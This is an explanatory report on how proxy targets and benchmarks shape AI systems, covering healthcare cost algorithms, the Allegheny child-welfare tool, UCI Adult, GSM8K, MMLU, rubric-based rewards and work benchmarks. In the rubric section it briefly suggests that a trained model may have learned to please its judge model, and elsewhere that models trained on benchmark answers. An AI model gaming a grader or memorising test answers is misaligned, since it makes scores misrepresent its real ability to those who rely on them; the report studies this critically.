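Eight tasks are too few to show that the scores don't help. Repeated actions are also a poor measure of success, because running the same test again after changing the code is good practice. In this comparison, the researchers also had no valid way to check whether the agents had fixed the bugs. Still, given this result, the method that uses more resources needs evidence that it works better.

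Another method in *Measure Before You Manage* uses importance weights that its designers set for each category, so it needs no ratings from a model. The agent's own text has a base weight of 0.8, source files 0.6 and tool output 0.5. The method then multiplies the base weight by a factor for the subtype, such as 1.4 for a diagnosis of the bug or 0.4 for a list of files. Before adjustments for age and length, a diagnosis written by the agent therefore scores 1.12, and a list of files returned by a tool scores 0.20.

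On the 15 tasks that the designers had used to develop these rules, the agent repeated 1.6 fewer actions per task than when it dropped the oldest items. On eight new tasks, the advantage shrank to 0.5 and came from only two of them. A record-keeping fault may have made the scores less accurate. The method lowers the score of any item marked as outdated. In one task, the agent read a file that hadn't changed, but the software recorded a new version of the file and marked five earlier tool results as outdated.

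## What happens when a convenient measure stands in for the outcome that matters?

A predictive program learns from past cases with recorded outcomes. The outcome it learns to predict is called its target variable. A hospital that wants to find the patients in most need has no record of "need", so designers usually pick something the database contains, such as what each patient cost. The program's accuracy then measures how well it predicts cost rather than need.

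### How an aim becomes a prediction problem

An employer might want personable sales staff, but sales are easier to measure than how personable someone is, so the model predicts sales figures instead. Passi and Barocas (2019) use this example in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* to argue that whether a system is fair often depends on what its designers chose to predict.

Some measures are less accurate for one group than another. Police forces that want to predict crime often train models on arrests, which also depend on whom the police stop. Developers then test these models against arrests too, so if the police wrongly arrest someone and the model predicts the arrest, the test counts the prediction as correct.

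One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at a large US company and watched its teams choose targets. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans, and sold these "leads" to dealers. A manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The target changed several times:

1. The business team agreed that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business, which meant somebody the dealer could finance.
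2. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became predicting which dealer would lend to which person.
3. Few dealers told CarCorp which loans they had approved. The team turned to credit scores, although it had them for only about 10% of leads, and only as ranges.
4. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The task became predicting whether someone's score was above 500.

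Many of the scores fell between 476 and 525, on either side of the cut-off. The models sorted these people little better than chance, and the company later halted the project.

With the target in step 2, a person with a score of 480 could still have reached a dealer who lent to people like them. With the target in step 4, dealers might never have seen that person's name. But the step 2 target would have carried over any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, and Passi and Barocas don't think either version is clearly fairer. Nobody on the project openly debated which was fairer. The choice depended mostly on the data the company had and the price of buying more.

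### Cost in place of illness

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from US healthcare. Many health systems there run care-management programs, which give extra help to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product, using about 100,000 of its risk scores, one per patient per year. According to MIT OpenCourseWare slides on the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the program considered those above the 55th for referral.

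The software predicted healthcare costs. Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that Black patients in the very high-risk group had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

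Suppose Ana and Beth both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. Ana lives near a clinic and has good insurance. Beth loses a day's pay whenever she sees a doctor, so she goes less often.

| | Ana | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 3 | 3 |
| Clinic visits, at $200 each | 15 ($3,000) | 4 ($800) |
| Tests and medicines | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| Total cost | $6,000 | $2,000 |

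If the program takes everyone with a predicted cost above $5,000, Ana gets a nurse and Beth doesn't. Beth's care costs about $667 per condition, so she would need eight conditions to qualify, while Ana qualifies with three. A better prediction of cost wouldn't help Beth, because a perfect one would be $2,000. If the target were the number of conditions instead of cost, the two women would get the same score.

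The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of the spending gap in the real data. If Black patients had 26.3% more conditions than white patients with equal costs, spending per condition was about 21% lower for Black patients (1/1.263 ≈ 0.79). This is only an illustration, because real costs don't rise in proportion to the number of conditions.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer rule. According to the health research foundation NIHCM, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next patient in line from each group was equally healthy. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Healthcare Dive misreported these figures as the proportion of all Black patients who would get help.

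The researchers also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second figure is still well below the simulation's, probably because the simulation used each patient's actual illnesses and a model has to predict them. Working with the software's developer, Obermeyer and colleagues combined predictions of health and cost into a new score, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

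A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. If Beth rarely sees a doctor, her kidney disease may go undiagnosed, and her record might show two conditions instead of three. The count would then understate how sick she is, as cost does, but probably by less, since one visit can be enough to record a diagnosis that then stays on file.

### Removal from home in place of harm

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-protection hotline decide which reports of suspected neglect to investigate. (State law requires them to investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect.) To help them decide, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016, which gives each child a risk score from 1 to 20.

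The developers wanted to predict future harm, but *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) explains why they couldn't do so directly. The ideal data would follow children for two years after a report without anyone intervening, but no county has such data. Official findings of maltreatment were not very meaningfully defined for most reports. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model, with only 21 suitable cases in about five years.

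That left two events in the county's records: a second report about a child whose case staff had decided not to investigate, and placement in foster care within two years. The developers later dropped the first, as Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) report in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Repeated calls often came from custody disputes, and a model that predicted them gave too much weight to Black children, who were over-represented among initial reports.

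The remaining target, removal from home, is a decision by the authorities, but the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". Vaithianathan and colleagues were more careful, acknowledging "valid concerns" that the model might be predicting how the system responds to a family rather than the underlying danger to the child.

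To check, they compared the scores with hospital records. The table shows odds ratios, which are the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk report divided by the odds after any other report. A ratio of 1 would mean no connection.

| Reason for hospital visit | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
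| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The link with injuries is good evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's habits. But the link is weaker for Black children, so a high score is a poorer guide to the danger they face. The developers included cancer because neglect doesn't cause it, and concluded that the tool was picking out children "at risk of abuse-related injuries only". But for children who weren't Black, the ratio for cancer was slightly higher than the ratio for abuse. Cancer is rare, so the true ratio for cancer could plausibly be anywhere from 1.16 to 2.43, but high-scoring children in this group may have gone to hospital more for all sorts of reasons.

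### The smaller choices inside the Allegheny tool

Designers still have many choices to make after they choose what a model will predict. In the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Gerchick and colleagues examined three sets of these choices in the version of the model that the county was using in 2021. The county had given them data and the model's weights, so they could retrain the model with parts removed. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen child whom the authorities later removed from home has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who stayed. The county's model scored 0.739, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

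**One score per household.** The model scores each child, but staff see only the highest score or a label based partly on it. Suppose a report concerns a five-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings score 10 and 18. The whole family is labelled "high risk", and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. Overall, 15% of children score 18 or above. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 1 − 0.85³ = 39% chance of at least one such score. Siblings' scores are likely to be similar, so the real effect should be smaller. Under this rule, 33% of Black households were labelled high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

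The model used juvenile probation records, which affected 27% of Black households and 9% of others. Removing them lowered AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737, but reduced the number of affected families labelled high risk by more than 10%. The model also used records of mental health and addiction services. The researchers found pairs of people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had such a record. Scores were up to three points higher when the record was present. Removing this information also barely changed AUC.

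Some variables permanently record whether a person has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits, and a parent can't do anything to change them. The jail variable applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of others. Without these variables, AUC was again 0.737. Among reports that named at least five people, the gap between the shares of Black and other households that the tool recommended investigating fell only from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6, so most of the gap had other causes.

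The county did not respond when Gerchick and colleagues twice asked for comment. Its spokesman later declined to answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about the critique, according to Ho and Burke in *Not magic*. In a footnote, the developers had called one cut-off for selecting variables "rather arbitrary". They told the news agency that the footnote referred to work done more than five years earlier, when they explored more than 800 variables.

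Ho and Burke (2023) reported in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* that the county had already defended the use of disability data by saying it "is predictive of the outcomes". This defence is weak when the outcome is the authorities' own decision to remove a child. Suppose that 5% of parents in each of two groups harm their children, but the authorities remove children from 5% of families in one group and 10% in the other. Families in the second group will then have twice the predicted risk, and later removals will seem to confirm the prediction. Traci LaLiberte, who researches child welfare and disability, told the Associated Press that disabled parents are over-represented in the system but that there is no evidence they harm their children more often.

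### Did the tool make decisions less equal?

The county has better evidence in its favour from after it introduced the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises work by two Stanford researchers, who compared decisions from before and after the tool's introduction, adjusting for differences between the children. It also summarises two other studies. (DHS is the county's Department of Human Services.)

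| Gap between Black and white children | Stanford study | Second study in Allegheny | Trial of a similar tool in Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 32% smaller | 46% smaller* | 50% smaller* |
| Cases opened | 92% smaller* | 91% smaller* | – |
| Removals from home | 100% smaller | 73% smaller* | – |
| Hospital admissions | – | – | 56% smaller* |

\* Statistically significant.

The Colorado trial is the strongest of the three because it assigned cases at random and measured hospital admissions, which don't depend on the judgement of child-protection staff. The Stanford comparison is harder to interpret because the county changed other policies during the same years and the later period included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Case openings also fell by almost as much for reports of abuse, where staff didn't use the tool.

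These results don't contradict Gerchick and colleagues, who compared the tool with other versions of itself, while the evaluators compared it with hotline staff working without it. A tool can make decisions more equal than they used to be and still leave them less equal than another version with almost the same accuracy would.

Staff don't always follow the scores, either. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored mid-range scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on a family's history and didn't account for its present situation, and they rarely changed their decisions to match. The choice of target, good or poor, should therefore have less effect in such an office. But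 in Allegheny, the default to investigate applies to the highest scores, the kind that workers in Wildeman's study noticed.

### An income line at $50,000

Designers can also lose information when they simplify a good measure of an outcome. Researchers who study fairness in prediction often test their methods on UCI Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to a public collection in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The survey recorded incomes in dollars, but the dataset shows only whether each person earned more than $50,000.

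*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) found more than 300 fairness papers that used the UCI Adult dataset, in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It also found that this threshold was unusually high. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and few Black people or women earned more than $50,000.

| Group | Share of the US group below $50,000 | Accuracy of a simple model |
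|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% |

A program that answered "below $50,000" for everyone would score roughly the figures in the middle column. The model beats that program by about 9 points overall, but by less than 4 for Black people and for women. Judged by its scores alone, the model seems to work best for these two groups, which is the reverse of what researchers usually find.

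To test other income thresholds, Ding and colleagues matched the dataset's rows to the original survey and recovered the incomes. They then trained a new model at each threshold, from $6,000 to $70,000. They also applied three standard methods for achieving demographic parity, which means that the model predicts "yes" equally often for each group.

Enforcing parity reduced accuracy much more when the income threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. A researcher who tested only the usual threshold would therefore underestimate how much accuracy is lost at a threshold near the middle of the income range. The threshold also affected how much one kind of fairness conflicted with another. With one of the methods, raising the threshold widened the gap between groups in how often the model correctly identified people who earned above it. At very high thresholds, so few people earned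 enough to qualify that the methods were hard to compare.

Some researchers have since changed the income threshold. *FETA* (2022) uses $30,000 because the experiments in *Retiring Adult* showed the most severe unfairness near that level. *FairRF* (2026) still uses $50,000. Ding and colleagues kept $50,000 in their main new dataset so that it could replace the old one, but they also published versions with other thresholds.

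### When a proxy is good enough

Designers usually defend a proxy by saying that nothing better is available. This is partly true of the Allegheny tool, since nobody could train a reliable model on 21 deaths and near-deaths. But the developers also had hospital records of injuries, which they used to check the model but not to train it. Injuries would have been an imperfect target too, because most are unrelated to abuse, and neglect often causes no injury. Still, a model trained on both injuries and the original proxy might have depended less on the authorities' past decisions.

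Another defence is that outsiders can check a model whose target is simple and recorded. *Allegheny County Department of Human Services Response to Independent Reviews* (2020) offers the model's weights on request and invites researchers to use the county's data. The ACLU's audit depended on this openness, but the families can't see their own scores.

In its *Response to Ethical Analysis by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services* (2017), the county also agreed with two ethicists that not using the tool would raise "significant ethical issues", because the tool was more accurate than existing decisions. But that accuracy is in predicting removal, so the argument depends on how closely removal is linked to harm.

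*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests testing a stand-in measure by checking whether it predicts related outcomes. Designers need to run this test separately for each group. Healthcare cost would pass for patients as a whole, because sicker people generally cost more to treat, but it fails when comparing Black and white patients who are equally ill.

Whether cost is a proxy depends on what the prediction is used for. For an insurer setting next year's budget, cost is the outcome that matters, and the prediction that Beth will cost $2,000 is correct. The same prediction is a poor guide for a hospital deciding who gets a nurse. A hospital that keeps both bills and diagnoses can check for this problem before using the software by comparing how many illnesses each group has among patients with equal scores.

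## What do benchmarks and scoring rubrics treat as success?

A benchmark score is also a proxy. Developers want to know whether a model can reason or do a job, but they measure how many of its answers to a fixed set of tasks match an answer key or satisfy a judge. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Since developers also use benchmark scores to choose training data, a poorly built test can affect the next model as well as the current one's reputation.

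### The four parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Part | In GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Phenomenon (what the benchmark is meant to measure) | Mathematical reasoning in several steps |
| Task | Short answers to word problems that use basic arithmetic |
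| Metric | Share of answers that exactly match the correct one |
| Claim | The score is useful for studying a model's informal reasoning |

A model can get a GSM8K problem wrong because it misread the question, reasoned badly or made an arithmetic error, and the metric scores all three the same. It can also get a problem right because the answer was in its training data. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that some had been trained on GSM8K answers. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about using it as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

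A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They recorded how each benchmark's designers had defined the phenomenon being measured, chosen the tasks and compared the results. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which has no agreed meaning. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had an uncontested definition.

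The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the tasks its designers could have used. Designers relied entirely on easily obtained data in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%. They drew at least some tasks at random from a defined range in only 17.1% of cases, though in 55.2% they deliberately picked at least some tasks to cover such a range, which can also work well. Convenient data can have hidden peculiarities. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it won't predict how the model handles larger numbers.

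Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or gave any estimate of uncertainty. Suppose one model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and another answers 156. Their scores are 80% and 78%, but if the models' errors are unrelated, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell that the difference is very weak evidence that the first model is better.

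The review's figures are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

### Can a benchmark measure general ability?

An earlier criticism concerned benchmarks said to measure something very broad. Researchers treated high scores on ImageNet and on GLUE, a set of language tests, as progress towards general "visual understanding" or "language understanding". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no dataset can support such a claim, because every dataset is "inherently specific, finite and contextual". The paper compares these benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book that is said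 to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for particular things, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper doesn't deny that the benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes.

This argument did not include an experiment. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a related question by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If benchmark labels are accurate, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. But the rankings agreed about as well across the two labels as within each one.

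This result complicates the museum argument. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single dimension of general ability may drive scores on many benchmarks. If so, the tests measure something broader than their labels suggest. But the pattern could also arise because models with more training are better at most things that researchers have thought to test. The result gives no evidence about untested tasks, the ones behind the museum's door marked "Everything Else".

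Two safety benchmarks for bias, or two for refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several different things. But a company that reports a good score on one of these tests has given little evidence of how its model would do on the others.

The scoring method also mattered. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if a language model graded the answers to both. Sharing this grading method predicted similar rankings better than testing the same subject did.

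Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, a widely used test of bias. One of its items says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may reason badly. When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, the order was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Since BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report for a new model, a developer could improve a model's reasoning and appear to have made it less biased.

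In another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, the same threshold as in the UCI Adult dataset. The model scores lower if it answers "yes" more often for one race or gender than for another. A model whose predictions reflect real income differences more accurately may therefore get a worse fairness score.

### Whose knowledge counts in MMLU?

A benchmark's questions can also favour knowledge of particular places. Developers often translate MMLU, the collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, to test models in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) took 2,850 of the original English questions, 50 from each subject, and had at least three people judge whether answering each one required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

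Global MMLU reports that 28% of the questions it examined from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that require geographical knowledge, 84.9% are about North America or Europe. Of those that require cultural knowledge, 86.5% are about Western culture, and about three-quarters of these concern the United States. The instructions for one subject, Moral Scenarios, specify "moral standards in the US", so even a perfect Swahili translation would still test a model's knowledge of American moral standards.

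Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each of 42 languages. They compared the ranking on all the annotated questions with the rankings on only the culturally sensitive questions and only the neutral ones. On average, the sensitive questions produced 5.7 changes of rank per language, and the neutral ones produced 3.4. The 5.7 changes added up to only 7.3 positions, so most of them were small.

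The difference between 5.7 and 3.4 is weaker evidence of a cultural effect than it looks. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking would resemble the full ranking even if culture had no effect. The two groups of questions also cover different subjects. Humanities account for 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the neutral ones, while science, technology and mathematics account for 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is good at history and poor at physics would therefore rank higher on the sensitive questions, whatever culture they came from. Isolating the effect of culture would require comparing equal numbers of sensitive and neutral questions from each subject.

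The evidence about what MMLU contains is much stronger, and it matters most for the claims people base on the scores. Questions about American law are reasonable in a test for an American law firm, but they are a poor way to find out how useful a model would be to a lawyer in Nairobi. Readers can't separate them from the chemistry questions in an overall score, so Singh and colleagues recommend reporting results for the two kinds of question separately.

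### When "essential" becomes 1.0

Unlike a multiple-choice question, advice to a patient has no answer key, so evaluators often mark it with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. HealthBench, for example, is a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with detailed rubrics written by physicians. Criteria can add points for something useful or subtract them for something harmful, so whoever sets the points has to decide how many clear explanations would make up for one dangerous omission.

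Rubrics now also shape how models behave, because developers use them in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a method for medical and scientific questions:

1. A language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes between 7 and 20 criteria. It labels each one "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall".
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
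3. A third model judges which criteria each answer meets.
4. A formula turns these judgements into a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to favour answers with higher rewards.

The formula is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues chose the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall. They word each pitfall so that an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

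Suppose a user writes that her father, who takes blood thinners, has fallen and hit his head. Answer A tells her to take him to hospital now and lists warning signs, but also suggests aspirin for his headache. Answer B doesn't suggest aspirin and explains that blood thinners make bleeding in the brain more likely, but it advises waiting until morning.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
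| Says to go to hospital now | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains the risk of bleeding | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Lists warning signs | Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | | 1.3/2.9 = 0.45 | 1.6/2.9 = 0.55 |

B wins, although it fails the only essential criterion. If the rubric labelled the explanation "optional" instead of "important", its weight would fall to 0.3, and A would win by 1.3/2.5 = 0.52 to 1.2/2.5 = 0.48. Both answers are bad, but training would push the model towards whichever one scored higher. In ordinary English, an answer that lacks something essential has failed, but this formula only gives an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, which two lesser criteria can together outweigh.

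Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights "can be brittle". They got their best results by showing the judging model the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This avoids hand-picked weights, but nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria against each other. The memory system whose percentages were only instructions to a language model had the same drawback.

Training with rubrics seems to work. The best rubric-trained version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a model trained on a judge's overall ratings without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both the training and the test, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. But the model also scored up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test, where that should matter much less.

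Researchers have started to use rubrics even where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument, which an automatic check of the result would miss.

### Two definitions of useful work

Some recent benchmarks test whether a model can do work that people pay for. Two appeared in October 2025. OpenAI made GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, made the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Both compare a model's work with a professional's, but their results gave very different impressions of what AI could do.

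| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with 220 in the set that experts graded | 240 projects, most of them from freelancers |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Who judges | Experts in the occupation, who aren't told which work is the model's | Three trained evaluators, by majority vote |
| Success | The model's work is as good as the professional's, or better | The same, and a reasonable client would accept it |
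| Left out | Manual work, communication between people, work that needs much unwritten knowledge | Physical work, contact with clients, teamwork |
| Best score in the 2025 paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |

No model had the top score on both tests. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were evaluated on both, and none of them completed more than 2.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. One likely reason for the gap is that these projects took professionals four times as long on average as the tasks in the other test. They also included more design work, such as architecture, video and games. An agent that could write a good report could still fail a design project by delivering pictures of a house that looked different in each one.

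Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations for the GDPval benchmark from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the occupations that earned the most in total wages and consisted mostly of digital work. They used GPT-4o to classify each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US government database O*NET, as digital or not. They then weighted the tasks by O*NET's scores for relevance, importance and frequency, and kept occupations whose weighted share of digital tasks was at least 60%. This is a sensible way to estimate effects on the economy, but it excludes unpaid work such as caring for a parent at home, however much that work matters.

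Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project but gave up because they found that a design could "technically satisfy rubric elements yet fail professional standards". Their evaluators instead compare the agent's work as a whole with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's experts. High agreement was easy to reach because almost all the work failed in 2025. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work.

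The main score counts every project equally, whether a client paid $10 or $10,000. The paper also adds up the price of the projects each agent completed, which changes the ranking. Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects, worth $858, while GPT-5 completed 1.7%, worth $1,180. Manus, the best agent, earned 1.2% of the total available, half the percentage of projects it completed.

Scores have since risen a great deal. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The same table, on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, these scores correspond to about 99, 51 and 50 successes. Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be chance, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a single project.

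The 2025 paper's conclusion that agents were far from able to do such work applied to that year's agents. But Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% doesn't mean it can do 41.3% of remote jobs. A freelance designer may spend much of a week finding out what a client wants and revising a draft the client dislikes. The benchmark tests none of this, because it excludes projects that require contact with the client and gives the agent all the information it needs in writing. GDPval has a similar gap, and a model's performance fell when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it less context.

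### Can a flawed test still rank systems correctly?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks while accepting most of the criticism of them. In an October 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that benchmarks encourage gaming, reproduce social biases and exaggerate what models can do, yet researchers who competed on them made real progress. He attributes this progress to rankings that were reliable even though the scores weren't.

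A test with strange labels and inflated scores can still help somebody choose the better of two designs. The best evidence for this comes from image recognition, where models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, generally did well on ImageNet too. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a similar result from 2019, when models were tested on a fresh set of ImageNet pictures. Their accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but their order hardly changed.

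Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 allows a small check of Hardt's argument on current models. It gives scores for the same five models on two coding benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. Each model's two scores differ by 17 to 24 points, but nine of the ten pairs of models come in the same order on both benchmarks, as the argument predicts. The order is less stable when the type of work changes. GPT-6 Astra is second of the five on FrontierSWE but last on OSWorld, a test of computer use.

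Changing only the scoring method can also change the order in which models rank. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, the table gives both a rubric score and an Elo rating. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning one.

| Model | Rubric | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
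| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

Opus 5.5 ranks fourth by rubric score and first by Elo. Its Elo lead over Fable 5.2 is tiny, but its 189-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon implies odds of about 3 to 1 that it would win a direct comparison, even though Gemini scores slightly higher on the rubric. The comparisons evidently depend on something that the rubric doesn't measure. A buyer looking for the best model for office work would have to decide which kind of success matters before either ranking could help.

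Hardt doesn't claim that rankings of language models are as stable as the old ImageNet rankings. One reason is that developers train models on different data, so a model may score well because it has had more training on that kind of question. Hardt proposes giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models' rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark became much more alike after equal training. This is a fair way to compare what the models could learn to do. But customers use a model as the company released it, so they benefit from any extra training it has had.

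When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding another model can also reverse the order of two existing ones. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks, B beats A on two, and the overall ranking adds up each model's positions, with the lowest total winning. A wins with 7 against B's 8. If a weak model, C, is then added and comes last on the first three tasks but between B and A on the other two, A's total rises to 9 and B's stays at 8. B now wins, although neither model's answers have changed.

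According to Hardt, adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way, and the risk grows as the tasks become more varied. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) traces this trade-off to work by Zhang and Hardt, who applied Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems, to benchmarks.

Hardt's defence therefore holds best where several tests use much the same well-defined task and the models have had similar preparation. It doesn't hold for the safety benchmarks that Desai and colleagues studied, where tests with the same label often ranked models differently. A developer who used one bias test to guide changes to a model could make it do worse on another.

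Even a reliable ranking can't show whether the best system is good enough to use. Koyejo compares a benchmark used to rank systems to a compass, and one used to decide whether a system is ready to a certificate. A development team needs only a compass, because a wrong reading usually wastes the team's own time, but a regulator needs a certificate, because other people will suffer the consequences if an unready system passes. The Remote Labor Index works well as a compass for a firm choosing between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. If the firm wants to send the work to clients unchecked, the same result is a warning, since Fable 5.2 fell short on nearly three projects in five.

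## Why are embedded categories hard to detect?

A missing or badly drawn category often doesn't lower a system's benchmark scores, because the people who test the system tend to use the same categories as the people who built it. Without a low score, developers may not notice that anything is wrong.

### Audits use the categories they are given

Suppose a bank's loan program records every applicant as male or female, and an auditor compares approval rates.

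| Recorded gender | Applicants | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Male | 500 | 300 | 60% |

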